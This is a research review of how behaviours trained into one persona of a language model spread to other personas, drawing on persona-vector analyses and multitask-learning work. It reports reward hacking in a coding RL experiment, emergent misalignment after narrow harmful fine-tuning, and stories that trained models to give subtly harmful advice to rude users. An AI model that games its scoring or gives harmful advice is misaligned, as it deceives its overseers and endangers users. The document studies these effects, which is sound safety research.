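The control is less reassuring, because it hardly changed the mentor's distance from the default, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell by 9 points, nearly half of the 20-point fall in the main experiment. The narrowness of reward hacking rose by 7.5 points. Extra training evidently changes narrowness by several points in either direction even when distance from the default hardly changes.

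The goblin behaviour is harder for the theory to explain. Alignment removed 94% of the mentor's distance from the default, but the behaviour remained almost as narrow as before, at 51.3 points. If distance were the main cause, narrowness should have fallen close to the 16.6 points measured for Qwen3-4B's helpful assistant. The distance measure may be too coarse. Even before alignment, the mentor's vector had a cosine of about 0.98 with the default's, so the predictor depends on small differences between nearly parallel vectors. Averaging over general web text may also miss whatever makes the goblin behaviour fit a nerdy mentor.

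The alignment stage could also have worked in a simpler way. Training a model to respond under the mentor's prompt as if the prompt weren't there teaches it to ignore the prompt. A trait learned afterwards then depends on little besides the user's message, so it appears whatever the prompt. This explanation doesn't require a default persona that influences the others.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for the Persona Hierarchy Model. Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Qwen2.5-32B automatically adds a system prompt beginning "You are Qwen" to training examples that have none. Removing this prompt during harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment on all three datasets, and more than halved it for risky financial advice. The theory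 predicts this if the prompt evokes the default persona. But if the prompt was restored for the tests, the change of context between training and testing could have lowered the rate by itself.

### From rows to cells

Narrowness summarises a whole row of the inheritance matrix, so none of this evidence shows whether the nurse or the pirate persona is more likely to inherit a trait.

The Persona Hierarchy Model also has an implication for individual cells, though Zhao and colleagues don't develop it. If a trait can pass only through the part that all personas share, then to a first approximation its rise in log-odds under a target persona is how far training the source moves the shared part, multiplied by how strongly that part influences the target. The first factor is the same for every target in a source's row, so every row should rank the targets in the same order, leaving out the source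 itself. If instead the pirate inherits mainly from the smuggler and the nurse mainly from the counsellor, traits must also be passing through parts that only some personas share.

Zhao and colleagues' grid of goblin rates for Llama-3.1-8B is the kind of data that could settle this, but they don't analyse the order within its rows. Their reinforcement learning experiment provides one short row. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems under an "expert Python programmer" prompt, with a flaw in the scoring that the model could exploit. The rate of reward hacking was 0% under every prompt before training, so the final rates are also the rises:

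| Test prompt | Reward hacking after training |
|---|---|
| Python programmer (source) | 49.8% |
| No system prompt (default) | 41.8% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% |
| Instruction not to hack | 53.6% |

The default persona inherited the least, and an explicit instruction not to hack gave no protection. The standard deviations are 6 to 9 points, so this ranking may well be noise. None of the four prompts describes a character far from the assistant, so this row doesn't test whether distant targets inherit less.

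Distance from the default might also be a proxy for distance from the other test prompts, since a source persona far from the default is probably far from most of them too. If traits passed directly between similar personas, with no shared part, traits trained into distant sources would still spread narrowly on average. The two explanations make different predictions for a source such as a consultant, which is near the default but far from bards and ghosts. Zhao and colleagues correlate narrowness only with distance from the default, so their results don't separate the two explanations.

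*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the distance between a test question and the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, strongly predicts how misaligned the model's answer to that question will be. This shows that predictions for individual targets are possible in a related setting, where the targets are questions and distance is measured from the training data rather than from the default persona.

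### Whether all personas move together

If traits spread through a part that personas share, fine-tuning should shift the activations of all personas in a similar direction. A small exploratory project in August 2026 tested this by computing persona vectors for 48 to 200 roles in each of several model families, before and after narrow fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment. One common shift accounted for most of the change in these vectors, and no role moved against it.

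The same shift appeared in a control model that stayed aligned after narrow fine-tuning, so much of it is an effect of fine-tuning in general rather than of misalignment spreading. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) estimated the drift caused by training that targets no particular trait, and found that this drift alone predicted how supervised fine-tuning would affect other traits, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Part of what looks like inheritance may therefore be drift. To separate the two, a researcher can train a control model under the same source persona with neutral answers, and subtract its changes from those of the model trained on the behaviour.

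The August project also found that, within each model family, the more misaligned fine-tunes were those in which the assistant's activations had moved further than those of the other roles. These models learned their bad behaviour in the default persona, so the assistant's extra movement may mean that training mainly affected the persona it was applied to. The average misalignment of the individual roles did not significantly track the model's overall misalignment. This fits poorly with the Persona Hierarchy Model, in which training the default persona should spread a trait most widely, so a more misaligned assistant should come with more misaligned characters. However, the project had only three to five fine-tunes per family, and the role prompts themselves may have affected the answers.

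Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct. If so, there may be no measurement taken before training that ranks the target personas well, because the personas themselves become less stable. They fine-tuned four large models on insecure code, with secure code as a control. Each model then played 100 personas, rating each of 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 ten times per persona. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before training, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Insecure training increased the spread between the personas' average ratings by 70% on average across the four models. The score for consistency across repeated answers fell by 75%, but it also fell by 60% in the control, so most of that instability comes with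 ordinary fine-tuning.

The differences between personas' ratings grew, so a common shift alone doesn't seem to explain these answers. Moving every persona's ratings by the same amount would leave the differences unchanged, or shrink them as ratings reached the end of the scale.

The evidence from activations is less clear. Costa and Vicente computed vectors for 1,000 personas in Qwen3-235B and estimated the effective number of dimensions along which they varied. At the final layer, this number fell 10.5% after insecure training, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than any change in the control. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was only about half a point. The measure ignores any movement that all personas share, so it cannot show whether a common shift also occurred, and a model could undergo both that shift and a loss of variation.

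Other evidence conflicts with a general collapse. In the August project, the effective number of dimensions rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls, though the project took activations from responses and Costa and Vicente took them from the end of the prompt. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report that the arrangement of personality traits in activation space is highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes. That fits a common shift better than a collapse, but it concerns traits, and a model's representations of flattery and cruelty could stay distinct while its representations of flattering and cruel characters merge.

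## Similarity between the trained and the untrained persona

A simpler hypothesis, which doesn't require a shared default persona, is that a persona inherits a trait to the extent that it resembles the persona that was trained on it. If so, the default persona inherits a lot from a consultant and little from a pirate only because it is more like the consultant, and a smuggler should inherit a lot from the pirate.

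The two hypotheses agree whenever the target is the default persona, because the source's similarity to the target is then the same thing as its closeness to the default. They disagree about some other cells of the inheritance matrix:

| Source → target | If traits spread through the default | If traits spread by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant → default | High | High |
| Consultant → pirate | Fairly high | Low |
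| Smuggler → default | Low | Low |
| Smuggler → pirate | Low | High |

A model could also combine the two, with part of a trait spreading everywhere and the rest passing only between similar personas.

### Stories with rival characters

The best evidence that similarity matters comes from fine-tuning on fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on thousands of short synthetic stories about people, then checked which characters' habits the models showed in ordinary chat. The model only writes about these characters, whereas the other experiments train a persona that a system prompt tells the model to play, so the results apply to inheritance between personas only by analogy.

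In each story, one character asks another for help. A typical dataset has 4,000 stories in which the helper is polite and helpful and 4,000 in which the helper is dismissive. In half the stories of each kind, the person asking tells the helper not to do something, and the helper abruptly starts talking about an animal. Helpful characters talk about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The trigger is the same for both, so the animal shows whose habit the model has picked up. Bees might be easier to learn than crows, so the researchers also trained models with the animals swapped and averaged the results.

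The model Kimi-K2.6 was trained to write these stories in response to ordinary requests for a story. In the tests, a second language model played a user who wanted help with an everyday task, such as caring for a puppy or planning a trip to Rome. After two turns, this user told the assistant not to do something. The assistant showed the helpful characters' marker in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' marker in about 10%.

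The researchers call this the affinity effect. It appeared with all five rivals they tried: a dismissive helper, a sarcastic one, a saboteur, a peer who both asks and answers questions, and a polite character who seeks help. The gap was smallest with the help-seeker, at about 20% against 30% for the helper. The assistant's odds favoured the helpful character over the dismissive one by a factor of 9, but over the help-seeker by only 1.7. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, though at lower rates, and with a different trigger (rudeness) and different markers (pirate speech and Shakespearean English).

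All of this fits either hypothesis, because the target was always the default persona.

### Changing the target

The researchers then gave the same trained models system prompts that matched the rival characters. Under a dismissive prompt, the model favoured the dismissive characters' marker over the helpful characters' marker, and a sarcastic prompt produced the same reversal for sarcastic characters. The reversals show that traits don't pass only through a part that all personas share. If they did, the characters with more influence on the default persona would also have more influence on every other persona.

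The match was looser for some personas. Prompts for a saboteur and a peer mostly suppressed the helpful characters' marker and did less to bring out the rival's. The dismissive prompt also caused a reversal in models trained on stories about helpful and sarcastic characters. No helper in those stories was meant to be dismissive, but dismissiveness was apparently close enough to sarcasm to have this effect.

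Another experiment varied the similarity in steps. This time the rival character was also helpful, but it was sarcastic, and its replies always included a numbered list and ended with a sentence in French. The researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, and each prompt explicitly ruled out the features they had not yet added. With no system prompt, the model mostly showed the ordinary helper's marker. With two features, the rival's marker was more common, and with all three, the ordinary helper's marker almost disappeared. This happened whether they started with sarcasm or with French.

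That is roughly what a similarity hypothesis predicts, but it also suggests that the similarity needn't involve personality. When the researchers started with French, the persona with two features was still polite and free of sarcasm, yet its lists and closing French sentence were enough for it to inherit the behaviour.

The effect doesn't seem to need a default persona either. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which has had no post-training and so has no default assistant, directly on the text of the stories. They then used sample dialogues to set up one persona as a helpful, honest assistant and another as Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The assistant favoured the helpful characters' marker over all five rivals. Fred favoured the dismissive and sarcastic characters' markers, though he still favoured the helper's over those of the peer and the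 help-seeker. Transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pre-training data.

The rival-pair design probably exaggerates how selective inheritance is. Each model saw 2,000 stories in which a dismissive character met the trigger and talked about crows, which is direct evidence that dismissive characters don't talk about bees. A lab that trains flattery into a tutor usually provides no such counterexamples, such as pirates who don't flatter. The experiments therefore show which of two competing sources a given persona follows, but not how far a trait would spread from one source alone.

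### Similar words or similar characters

A simple association between words, such as mentioning crows after "don't", could be learned without representing any character, but it does not easily explain the affinity effect. In the training stories both animals follow the same trigger equally often, so such an association would produce both markers at similar rates under every persona. The effect also persists, at lower rates, when the trigger comes in the user's first message, which is earlier than it ever came in the stories. At that point the assistant has written nothing whose tone the model could match to a character's.

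Other experiments in *Story Imprinting* involve traits that no fixed set of words could convey. In 100 of the 6,000 stories in one dataset, a helper began giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. The tests covered subjects such as insulin doses and mortgage payments, which are very different from the everyday topics of the stories. Some of the harmful advice may have come from the model giving in to an unhappy user. In a stricter test with fixed messages, training on 100 such stories had almost no effect, while training on 2,000 led to unsafe recommendations in 8% to 64% of replies to a rude user, depending on the scenario.

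Another dataset conveyed the trait only through hints in the narration. Helpers gave good advice on spreadsheets while their posture and gestures hinted that they disliked the work, and the researchers removed any story that stated the preference outright. Kimi-K2.6 then chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 66% after stories that hinted at the opposite preference and 43% after neutral ones. No character in the stories made such a choice. These two experiments show that abstract traits can pass from characters to the assistant. They had no rival characters, so they didn't test whether similarity determines which traits pass.

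Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model might learn to associate crows with curt replies, or with lists and French, and the similarity would then be between texts more than between characters. The first-message test is evidence against this explanation for the default persona, but if a system prompt includes an instruction to reply curtly, the model can pick up the style from it before writing anything.

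### Inferring similarity from inheritance

If similarity governs which habits the assistant picks up, researchers can also use those habits to infer whom the assistant resembles. *Story Imprinting* does this with universities. The researchers wrote stories with a placeholder for the university named on a helper's sweatshirt or mug, and filled in the name last, so characters from Yale or Cambridge differed from those from Wichita State or Northern Iowa only in the university's name. When someone said they were confused, helpers from one group made comparisons to otters and helpers from the other made comparisons to octopuses. Another version swapped the animals. GPT-4.1 showed the elite-university characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's habit in 21.7%.

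The gap was in the same direction in all six combinations of animals and prose style that the researchers tried with GPT-4.1, but it ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. With Kimi-K2.6, the rates were 44.7% against 13.0% in one setting, and 26.5% against 23.3% at a learning rate five times higher. The main affinity experiments used that higher rate and still produced large gaps, so a university's name is probably a much weaker cue than a helpful manner.

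Opinions also passed to the assistant. When elite characters argued for giving priority to future generations and the others argued for helping people alive today, GPT-4.1 took the future-focused side in 54.8% of its answers to open questions. That share was 21.1% when the universities were swapped and 27.5% when they were assigned at random.

*Story Imprinting* concludes that models represent the assistant as more similar to people from elite universities. That may be right, but the experiment measured similarity by inheritance, so it can't also be evidence that similarity predicts inheritance. The model may instead give more weight to prestigious sources. The paper doubts this, citing earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on which claims a model absorbed, but that work didn't test competing sources against each other.

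The researchers judged similarity by intuition, even for helpful and dismissive characters. They describe the effect as a match between the model's internal state in the story and its state in the chat, and deliberately leave open how to compute that match. Forecasting requires a numerical measure of similarity before training.

### Measuring similarity inside a model

The obvious measure of similarity is the cosine between the two personas' vectors. Researchers build these vectors in at least two ways. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 responses for each role by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. They discarded responses in which a judge found that the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over all tokens in the remaining responses. A pirate's vector built this way partly reflects what pirates talk about. Zhao and colleagues used activations at the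 last token before the response, which capture the model's state before it has written anything in character. Neither team compared the two methods as predictors of inheritance.

The choice of layer also matters. Zhao and colleagues used middle layers because early layers mainly encode the wording of the prompt and late layers increasingly specialise in predicting the next token. Two prompts that describe the same character in different words could therefore look dissimilar in an early layer. Lu and colleagues also worked mostly with the middle layer.

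Raw cosines have a further problem. A model's activations share a large component whatever persona it plays, because every response is fluent text in the same chat format. Two vectors that both contain this component point in nearly the same direction, however different the characters are. In this invented example, each persona vector has three entries, and the 20 is common to all of them:

| Persona | Vector | Raw cosine with tutor | Vector minus the mean | Cosine after subtraction |
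|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | (20, 2, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Nurse | (20, 5, 1) | 0.988 | (0, 5, 1) | 0.98 |
| Clerk | (20, 0, −1) | 0.994 | (0, 0, −1) | 0.00 |
| Pirate | (20, −7, 0) | 0.906 | (0, −7, 0) | −1.00 |

The raw cosines are all above 0.9, and they wrongly rank the clerk above the nurse in similarity to the tutor. The nurse differs from the average persona in almost the same direction as the tutor, but by more, while the clerk differs in an unrelated direction. The clerk's difference is so small that its vector stays close to the common component, which gives it a high raw cosine with every persona. Subtracting the mean vector, here (20, 0, 0), corrects the ranking.

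Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean across roles before looking for the directions along which roles differ. Zhao and colleagues measured distance from the default with raw cosines, which helps to explain why even the playful mentor's vector was nearly parallel to the default's. A raw cosine can still be informative, as Zhao and colleagues' correlations show, but it tends to be high between any bland persona and every other.

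Subtracting the mean also has drawbacks. The result depends on which personas go into the mean, so adding fifty pirate personas to the set would change the similarity between the tutor and the nurse. Subtraction also discards the common component, which is relevant because gradient alignment depends partly on the inner product of the activations under two personas, and the common component adds to that inner product for every pair. This may partly explain why a trait spreads to every persona to some degree. Removing the common component should help a predictor rank the targets in a row, but could make a prediction of the row's average less accurate.

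In this example, the plain inner product ranks the personas correctly without any subtraction. The tutor's inner products with the nurse, clerk and pirate are 410, 400 and 386. The ranking error came from dividing by the vectors' lengths, as it did when the cosine misranked personas in the earlier toy model.

### The same trait under different personas

Even a perfect measure of persona similarity might miss what matters for a particular trait. Most trait vectors are extracted from the default persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026 workshop) extracted them again while the model played other personas, and found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona.

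The differences corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering (adding a trait vector to the activations to strengthen the trait) and in how well probes worked (simple formulas that detect a trait from the activations). This is a problem for predicting inheritance from persona similarity. A tutor and a nurse may be alike overall, but if the model produces the nurse's flattery in a different way, training the tutor to flatter may not affect the nurse. Conversely, two otherwise dissimilar personas could share whatever produces the trait.

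Other evidence suggests that personas share more than this implies. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to score how much it favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the activations, using only the default persona. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with an evil persona's scores, even though those scores had a correlation of −0.146 with the default persona's. A probe that had learned only what the default persona likes would have failed on the evil persona.

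That is far below the 0.87 the probe reached on the default persona, but it has the right sign. Gilg and colleagues repeated the test for all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas. In every pair, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's preferences did. The probes' predictions were still biased towards the persona they were trained on, so the sharing is incomplete.

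The shared direction also affects behaviour. The researchers pushed the activations for one task along it and those for the other against it. Averaged over six personas, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to 95%, depending on the strength and sign of the push. In open-ended conversation, the same push could make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. The same direction can therefore produce different behaviour in different personas. If training changed the model along such a direction, a trait might become more common under one persona and rarer under another.

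These findings are compatible with the workshop paper's, since a model can represent a trait in partly shared and partly persona-specific ways. The two sets of findings also concern different properties. A preference between tasks is more general than assertiveness, and personas may share it unusually widely.

### Which similarity should predict better

The gradient formula suggests that both kinds of similarity matter. Comparing persona vectors approximates one of the two factors in gradient alignment, the similarity of the activations. Comparing trait vectors extracted separately under the tutor and the nurse comes closer to the other factor, how similarly a matrix's outputs affect the trait under the two personas. But the match is loose, because a trait vector records how activations differ when the trait is present, not what causes the trait.

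Similarity between trait representations should predict spread better than persona similarity when comparing several traits. Persona similarity, like distance from the default, has the same value for every trait, but some traits spread more than others. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy spread much more widely than goblins. Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy spread almost completely across topics, while unsafe advice did not.

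It is less clear whether trait vectors or persona vectors better rank the targets of a single trait. Extracting a trait vector under a persona requires responses from that persona both with and without the trait, and an angel persona, for example, may produce very few insults to average. The resulting vector could be noisy enough to rank targets less accurately than a persona vector, which researchers can compute once per persona and reuse for every trait.

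None of these studies trains a trait into one prompted persona and then checks whether either measure ranks the targets correctly. *Story Imprinting* varies similarity but doesn't measure it in the activations, and the workshop paper compares trait representations with steering and probing, not with the effects of training.

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments comes close to directly testing whether similarity governs inheritance. It aligned the playful mentor with the amnesiac before training goblins into the mentor. If similarity governs inheritance, goblins should have increased more under the amnesiac prompt than under those of the other untrained personas. Narrowness hardly changed, but it averages over every prompt except the mentor's, so it could easily hide a large rise in one persona.

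## What multitask learning found about predicting transfer between tasks

In multitask learning, one model learns several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and finding edges in the same photographs. Crawshaw (2020) explains in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* that the model uses what it learns from each task on the others, so it needs less data and overfits less. But training on one task can also make the model worse at another, and a developer with nine tasks has 511 possible combinations to try. Researchers were therefore trying to predict which tasks help or harm each other years before the same question came up for personas.

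Multitask learning results can be applied to personas by treating each persona as a task. A task's loss is the number that training is meant to lower. For a trait, the loss can be the negative log-probability of example answers that show the trait. If the trait is flattery, a fall in the pirate's loss means that the pirate has become more likely to flatter. Unlike personas, which share every weight, most multitask networks also have a small separate output part for each task.

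### Joint training and spillover

The field's usual measure of transfer compares joint training with separate training:

gain = (loss after separate training − loss after joint training) / loss after separate training

If a network's depth estimation loss is 0.50 when it trains on depth alone and 0.45 when it also trains on edge detection, the gain for depth is 10%. The network trains on depth in both cases, whereas an untrained persona gets no training of its own, so any behaviour it inherits comes entirely from training the source persona.

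Inheritance can be total even when joint training brings almost no gain. Suppose flattery trained into a tutor persona spreads fully to a pirate persona. Training both to flatter together would give the pirate almost no gain over training it on its own, because its own examples would have taught it to flatter anyway.

In transfer learning, developers train a network on one task and then adapt it to another, using some data from the new task. Taskonomy, a 2018 study by Zamir and others, measured this transfer between 26 visual tasks. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) tested whether transfer between tasks corresponds to the gains from training on them jointly. They chose five Taskonomy tasks and trained a small network on every combination of them, then repeated the experiment with a larger network, with a twentieth of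 the data, and with a different set of five tasks.

The correlation between the two measures across ten pairs of tasks was slightly negative in all four settings, between −0.12 and −0.24. Ten pairs are too few to show that the measures are unrelated, because a correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.70 to 0.55. Three of the settings also use the same ten pairs, so their results aren't independent. But if joint training and transfer learning don't visibly agree, findings about joint training are weak evidence about spillover, unless they concern something that both depend on. The obvious candidate is the effect of one task's gradient on another task's loss.

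### The effect of one step on another task

Fifty and colleagues measure that effect directly. During joint training, they take a trial step on task i alone, check the loss of task j on the same batch of examples, and undo the step. The task affinity of i for j is

Z(i→j) = 1 − (loss of j after the step on i) / (loss of j before the step)

If the step lowers j's loss from 2.00 to 1.90, the score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.04, the score is −0.02. Fifty and colleagues average the scores over all of training, then group the tasks so that each trains alongside those that most reduce its loss.

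For a small step of plain gradient descent, the score is asymmetric only because it divides by a different loss in each direction. The fall in j's loss after a step on i is about η times the inner product of the two gradients, as in the formula for personas, and so is the fall in i's loss after a step on j. If this fall is 0.10, j's loss is 2.00 and i's is 0.50, then Z(i→j) is 0.05 and Z(j→i) is 0.20. The two scores therefore differ in size but have the same sign.

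Fifty and colleagues designed the score for joint training, but it fits inheritance better. A researcher can take one training step under the tutor's prompt and check how the loss changes for every other persona. Over a full run on the tutor alone, with losses measured on fixed test examples, these changes compound to give the total effect. Two steps with a score of 0.05 each lower the pirate's loss from 2.00 to 1.90 and then to 1.805. Averaging the score over the full run would measure inheritance instead of predicting it.

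The averaged score has a mixed record as a predictor of joint-training gains. For each of nine facial attributes, Fifty and colleagues picked the training partner with the highest score and compared the resulting accuracy with what the best partner achieved. The correlation across the attributes was 0.93, but it drops to about 0.63 without one attribute that had an unusually large gain. For another attribute, whose candidate partners had nearly equal scores, the highest-scoring partner was the worst one.

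*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between the scores themselves and the measured gains of pairs, using the same nine attributes. A weak predictor can still be worth using. On five visual tasks, the groups that Fifty and colleagues chose had a total test loss 10% lower than a single network trained on all five.

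Fifty and colleagues also warn against reading a high affinity as proof that two tasks are similar.

### Gradient conflict and attempts to remove it

Two objectives are in gradient conflict when the weight changes they ask for have a negative cosine, so that a small step for one sets the other back. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part. If tasks i and j ask for conflicting changes gᵢ and gⱼ, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

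gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ

and adjusts gⱼ in the same way, using the original gᵢ.

In a network with two weights, one task's update might be (1, 0) and the other's (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1 and the squared length of (−1, 1) is 2, so (1, 0) becomes (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). This is perpendicular to (−1, 1), so to first order it no longer affects the other task. By the same rule, (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1).

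Adding the original changes gives (0, 1), which makes no progress on the task whose original change was (1, 0). Adding the projected changes gives (0.5, 1.5), which makes 0.5 progress on that task and the same progress as before on the other, though the step is longer.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to do harm when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. First-order estimates then overestimate the benefit to the dominant task and underestimate the damage to the other. They don't consider conflict alone harmful, because following the average gradient should normally still lower the total loss. With PCGrad, they reported improvements of more than 30 percentage points on multi-task reinforcement learning problems.

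If conflict makes tasks harm each other, removing it with PCGrad should reliably produce better networks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and similar methods with simply adding up the losses. None of them consistently beat the plain sum when it also had standard protection against overfitting. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods had worked partly by reducing overfitting.

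Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion with models that translate English into French and a second language. PCGrad and similar methods did no better than a well-chosen fixed weighting of the two losses, and computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues attribute some earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines. When they simulated searches over only three widely spaced learning rates, the choice of rates made results vary 6 to 7 times as much as the random seed did, so a new method could easily appear better for that reason alone.

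*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) had already reported that PCGrad works well only if it performs its projections in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right.

### Conflict and final accuracy

A method for removing conflict could fail for reasons unrelated to conflict, so a direct test is more informative. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) divided a standard image dataset into 20 small classification tasks and trained three of them as targets, each with many random sets of partner tasks. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation, including less consistent gradients and a loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights. But conflict had very little correlation with the target's accuracy on new images, and the fish classification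 task did best with the partners that conflicted with it most.

The way Mueller and colleagues measured conflict may explain part of this result. They took the cosine between the target task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, including the target's own. For n unrelated tasks with gradients of equal length, that cosine is 1/√n, or 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. A low value can therefore just mean that the target was trained with many other tasks, which also add training data.

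Another experiment by Mueller and colleagues suggests a deeper reason. They split a set of clothing images in half and trained a network on the first half. Adding the second half as an extra task improved accuracy on the first task, while adding it with shuffled labels reduced accuracy. Both effects appeared early, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and were present when comparing networks with the same training loss. The first-order formula predicts changes in loss, so it doesn't predict differences in accuracy between networks with equal loss.

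Gradient alignment is a poor predictor of accuracy after joint training, but this result is less damaging for predictions about personas. In joint training, the model learns the target task mostly from that task's own examples, and the other tasks affect how well that learning generalises. An untrained persona has no examples of its own. Its behaviour changes only because of training steps on the source persona, and researchers can compute its gradient on the same kind of prompts that they will later test. Gradient alignment might therefore still predict inheritance, but experiments on language models would have to show whether it does.

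### Predicting gains from measured gains

Standley and colleagues found that they could estimate how well a task would do in a larger group by averaging its results when trained in pairs. But the results for pairs depended heavily on the set-up. Training alongside surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces) improved the detection of key points by 1.4% in the small network and by 89% in the large one. In the large network trained on little data, it made detection 1.4% worse. Across all pairs, the correlation between gains in the small and large networks was only 0.08.

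Similar tasks didn't reliably help each other either. Depth and surface normals both describe 3D shape, and Taskonomy had found stronger transfer between them than between any other pair of the first five tasks. But training them jointly in the small network made performance on them 0.5% worse on average. In the second set of tasks, four that also concern 3D shape did mostly help each other. Task similarity evidently helps predict transfer, but not consistently across set-ups.

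In *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2023) looked for better predictors on a larger scale. They trained a network on each pair of tasks in four datasets, including 9,591 pairs in a dataset of exam scores from 139 schools. They then tested more than 60 measurements as predictors of how much each pair gained from joint training.

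The affinity score of Fifty and colleagues correlated strongly with the gains in two of the four datasets, but Ayman and colleagues left it out of their work on larger groups because it took a lot of computation and predicted the pairs' gains poorly overall. Distances between the tasks' training examples predicted the gains better, as did the shape of each task's learning curve when it trained alone, and neither requires joint training. Ayman and colleagues' best predictor for larger groups of neural-network tasks still explained only 5% to 46% of the variance in gains, depending on the dataset.

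### Adding a learned correction to gradient scores

In 2026, Ayman and the same two colleagues returned to using gradients. They train one network on all the tasks and, at each step, take the inner product between task j's gradient and the weight change that task i would cause. Dividing this by j's loss approximates the earlier affinity score without any trial steps. They average the result over training and over the other tasks in a group.

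Next they train separate networks on a few groups, measure the actual gains and fit two corrections. A flexible curve converts scores into predicted gains, and a regression on which tasks are in the group predicts the remaining errors. These are the correlations between predicted and measured gains in groups that the predictor had not seen:

| Dataset | Score of Fifty and colleagues | Corrected score, 5 measured groups | Corrected score, 10 measured groups |
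|---|---|---|---|
| Facial attributes | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Molecule binding | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Bus ridership | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The curve helps because an affinity score and a gain are different quantities, and the relation between them needn't be a straight line. Using a curve instead of a line raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.84 for the transformer data but made no difference for the facial attributes.

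The regression helps because gradient scores tend to be consistently wrong about particular tasks. If a task does worse when trained with others than its gradient scores predict, a few measured groups are enough to reveal it. Correcting a roughly right estimate also takes less data than learning to predict gains from scratch. With ten measured groups, the regression raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.45 for facial attributes and from 0.36 to 0.50 for molecules.

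The 2026 predictor was more accurate than the 2023 one on some data and less accurate on other data. With ten measured groups in the molecule data, the 2023 predictor explained 48% of the variance in a group's total gain, and the 2026 predictor explained 36%. On bus ridership, the 2026 predictor explained 12%, while the 2023 predictor did worse than always guessing the average. The 2023 method also takes far more compute because it requires a trained network for every pair of tasks.

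### From tasks to personas

These experiments all trained networks on tasks such as labelling images or forecasting demand, and none fine-tuned a language model on a trait. Their numbers therefore don't apply to personas, but some of the difficulties in predicting transfer probably do.

Transfer between two tasks can help one and harm the other. In the small network that Standley and colleagues trained, adding surface normals improved segmentation (labelling each region of an image) by 8.5%, while adding segmentation made surface normals 11.3% worse. Across their experiments, surface normals helped the other task in 15 of 16 pairs but tended to do worse itself. A single small step of plain gradient descent can't produce these opposite effects, so they must come from something else, such as later changes in the gradients or effects on generalisation.

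A persona might likewise pass traits on easily but rarely pick them up. The cosine between two persona vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this. A learned correction could, but it would require training a few source personas and measuring how much the others inherit from each. A lab could then estimate how far each target persona's inheritance tends to depart from its gradient score, and apply that correction to the next source. This would work only if a target that resists traits from one source also resists them from others.

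It also matters when in training the scores are measured. When Fifty and colleagues used scores from only the first quarter of training, the advantage of their groups over random ones fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. In the very first steps, all the tasks seemed to help each other about equally, perhaps because the network was still learning features useful for any face. Scores from those steps would have been little help in choosing groups. A language model has already learned general features before fine-tuning, so its first gradients may be more informative. But if it begins by learning the format of the example answers, every persona could shift in the same way at first.

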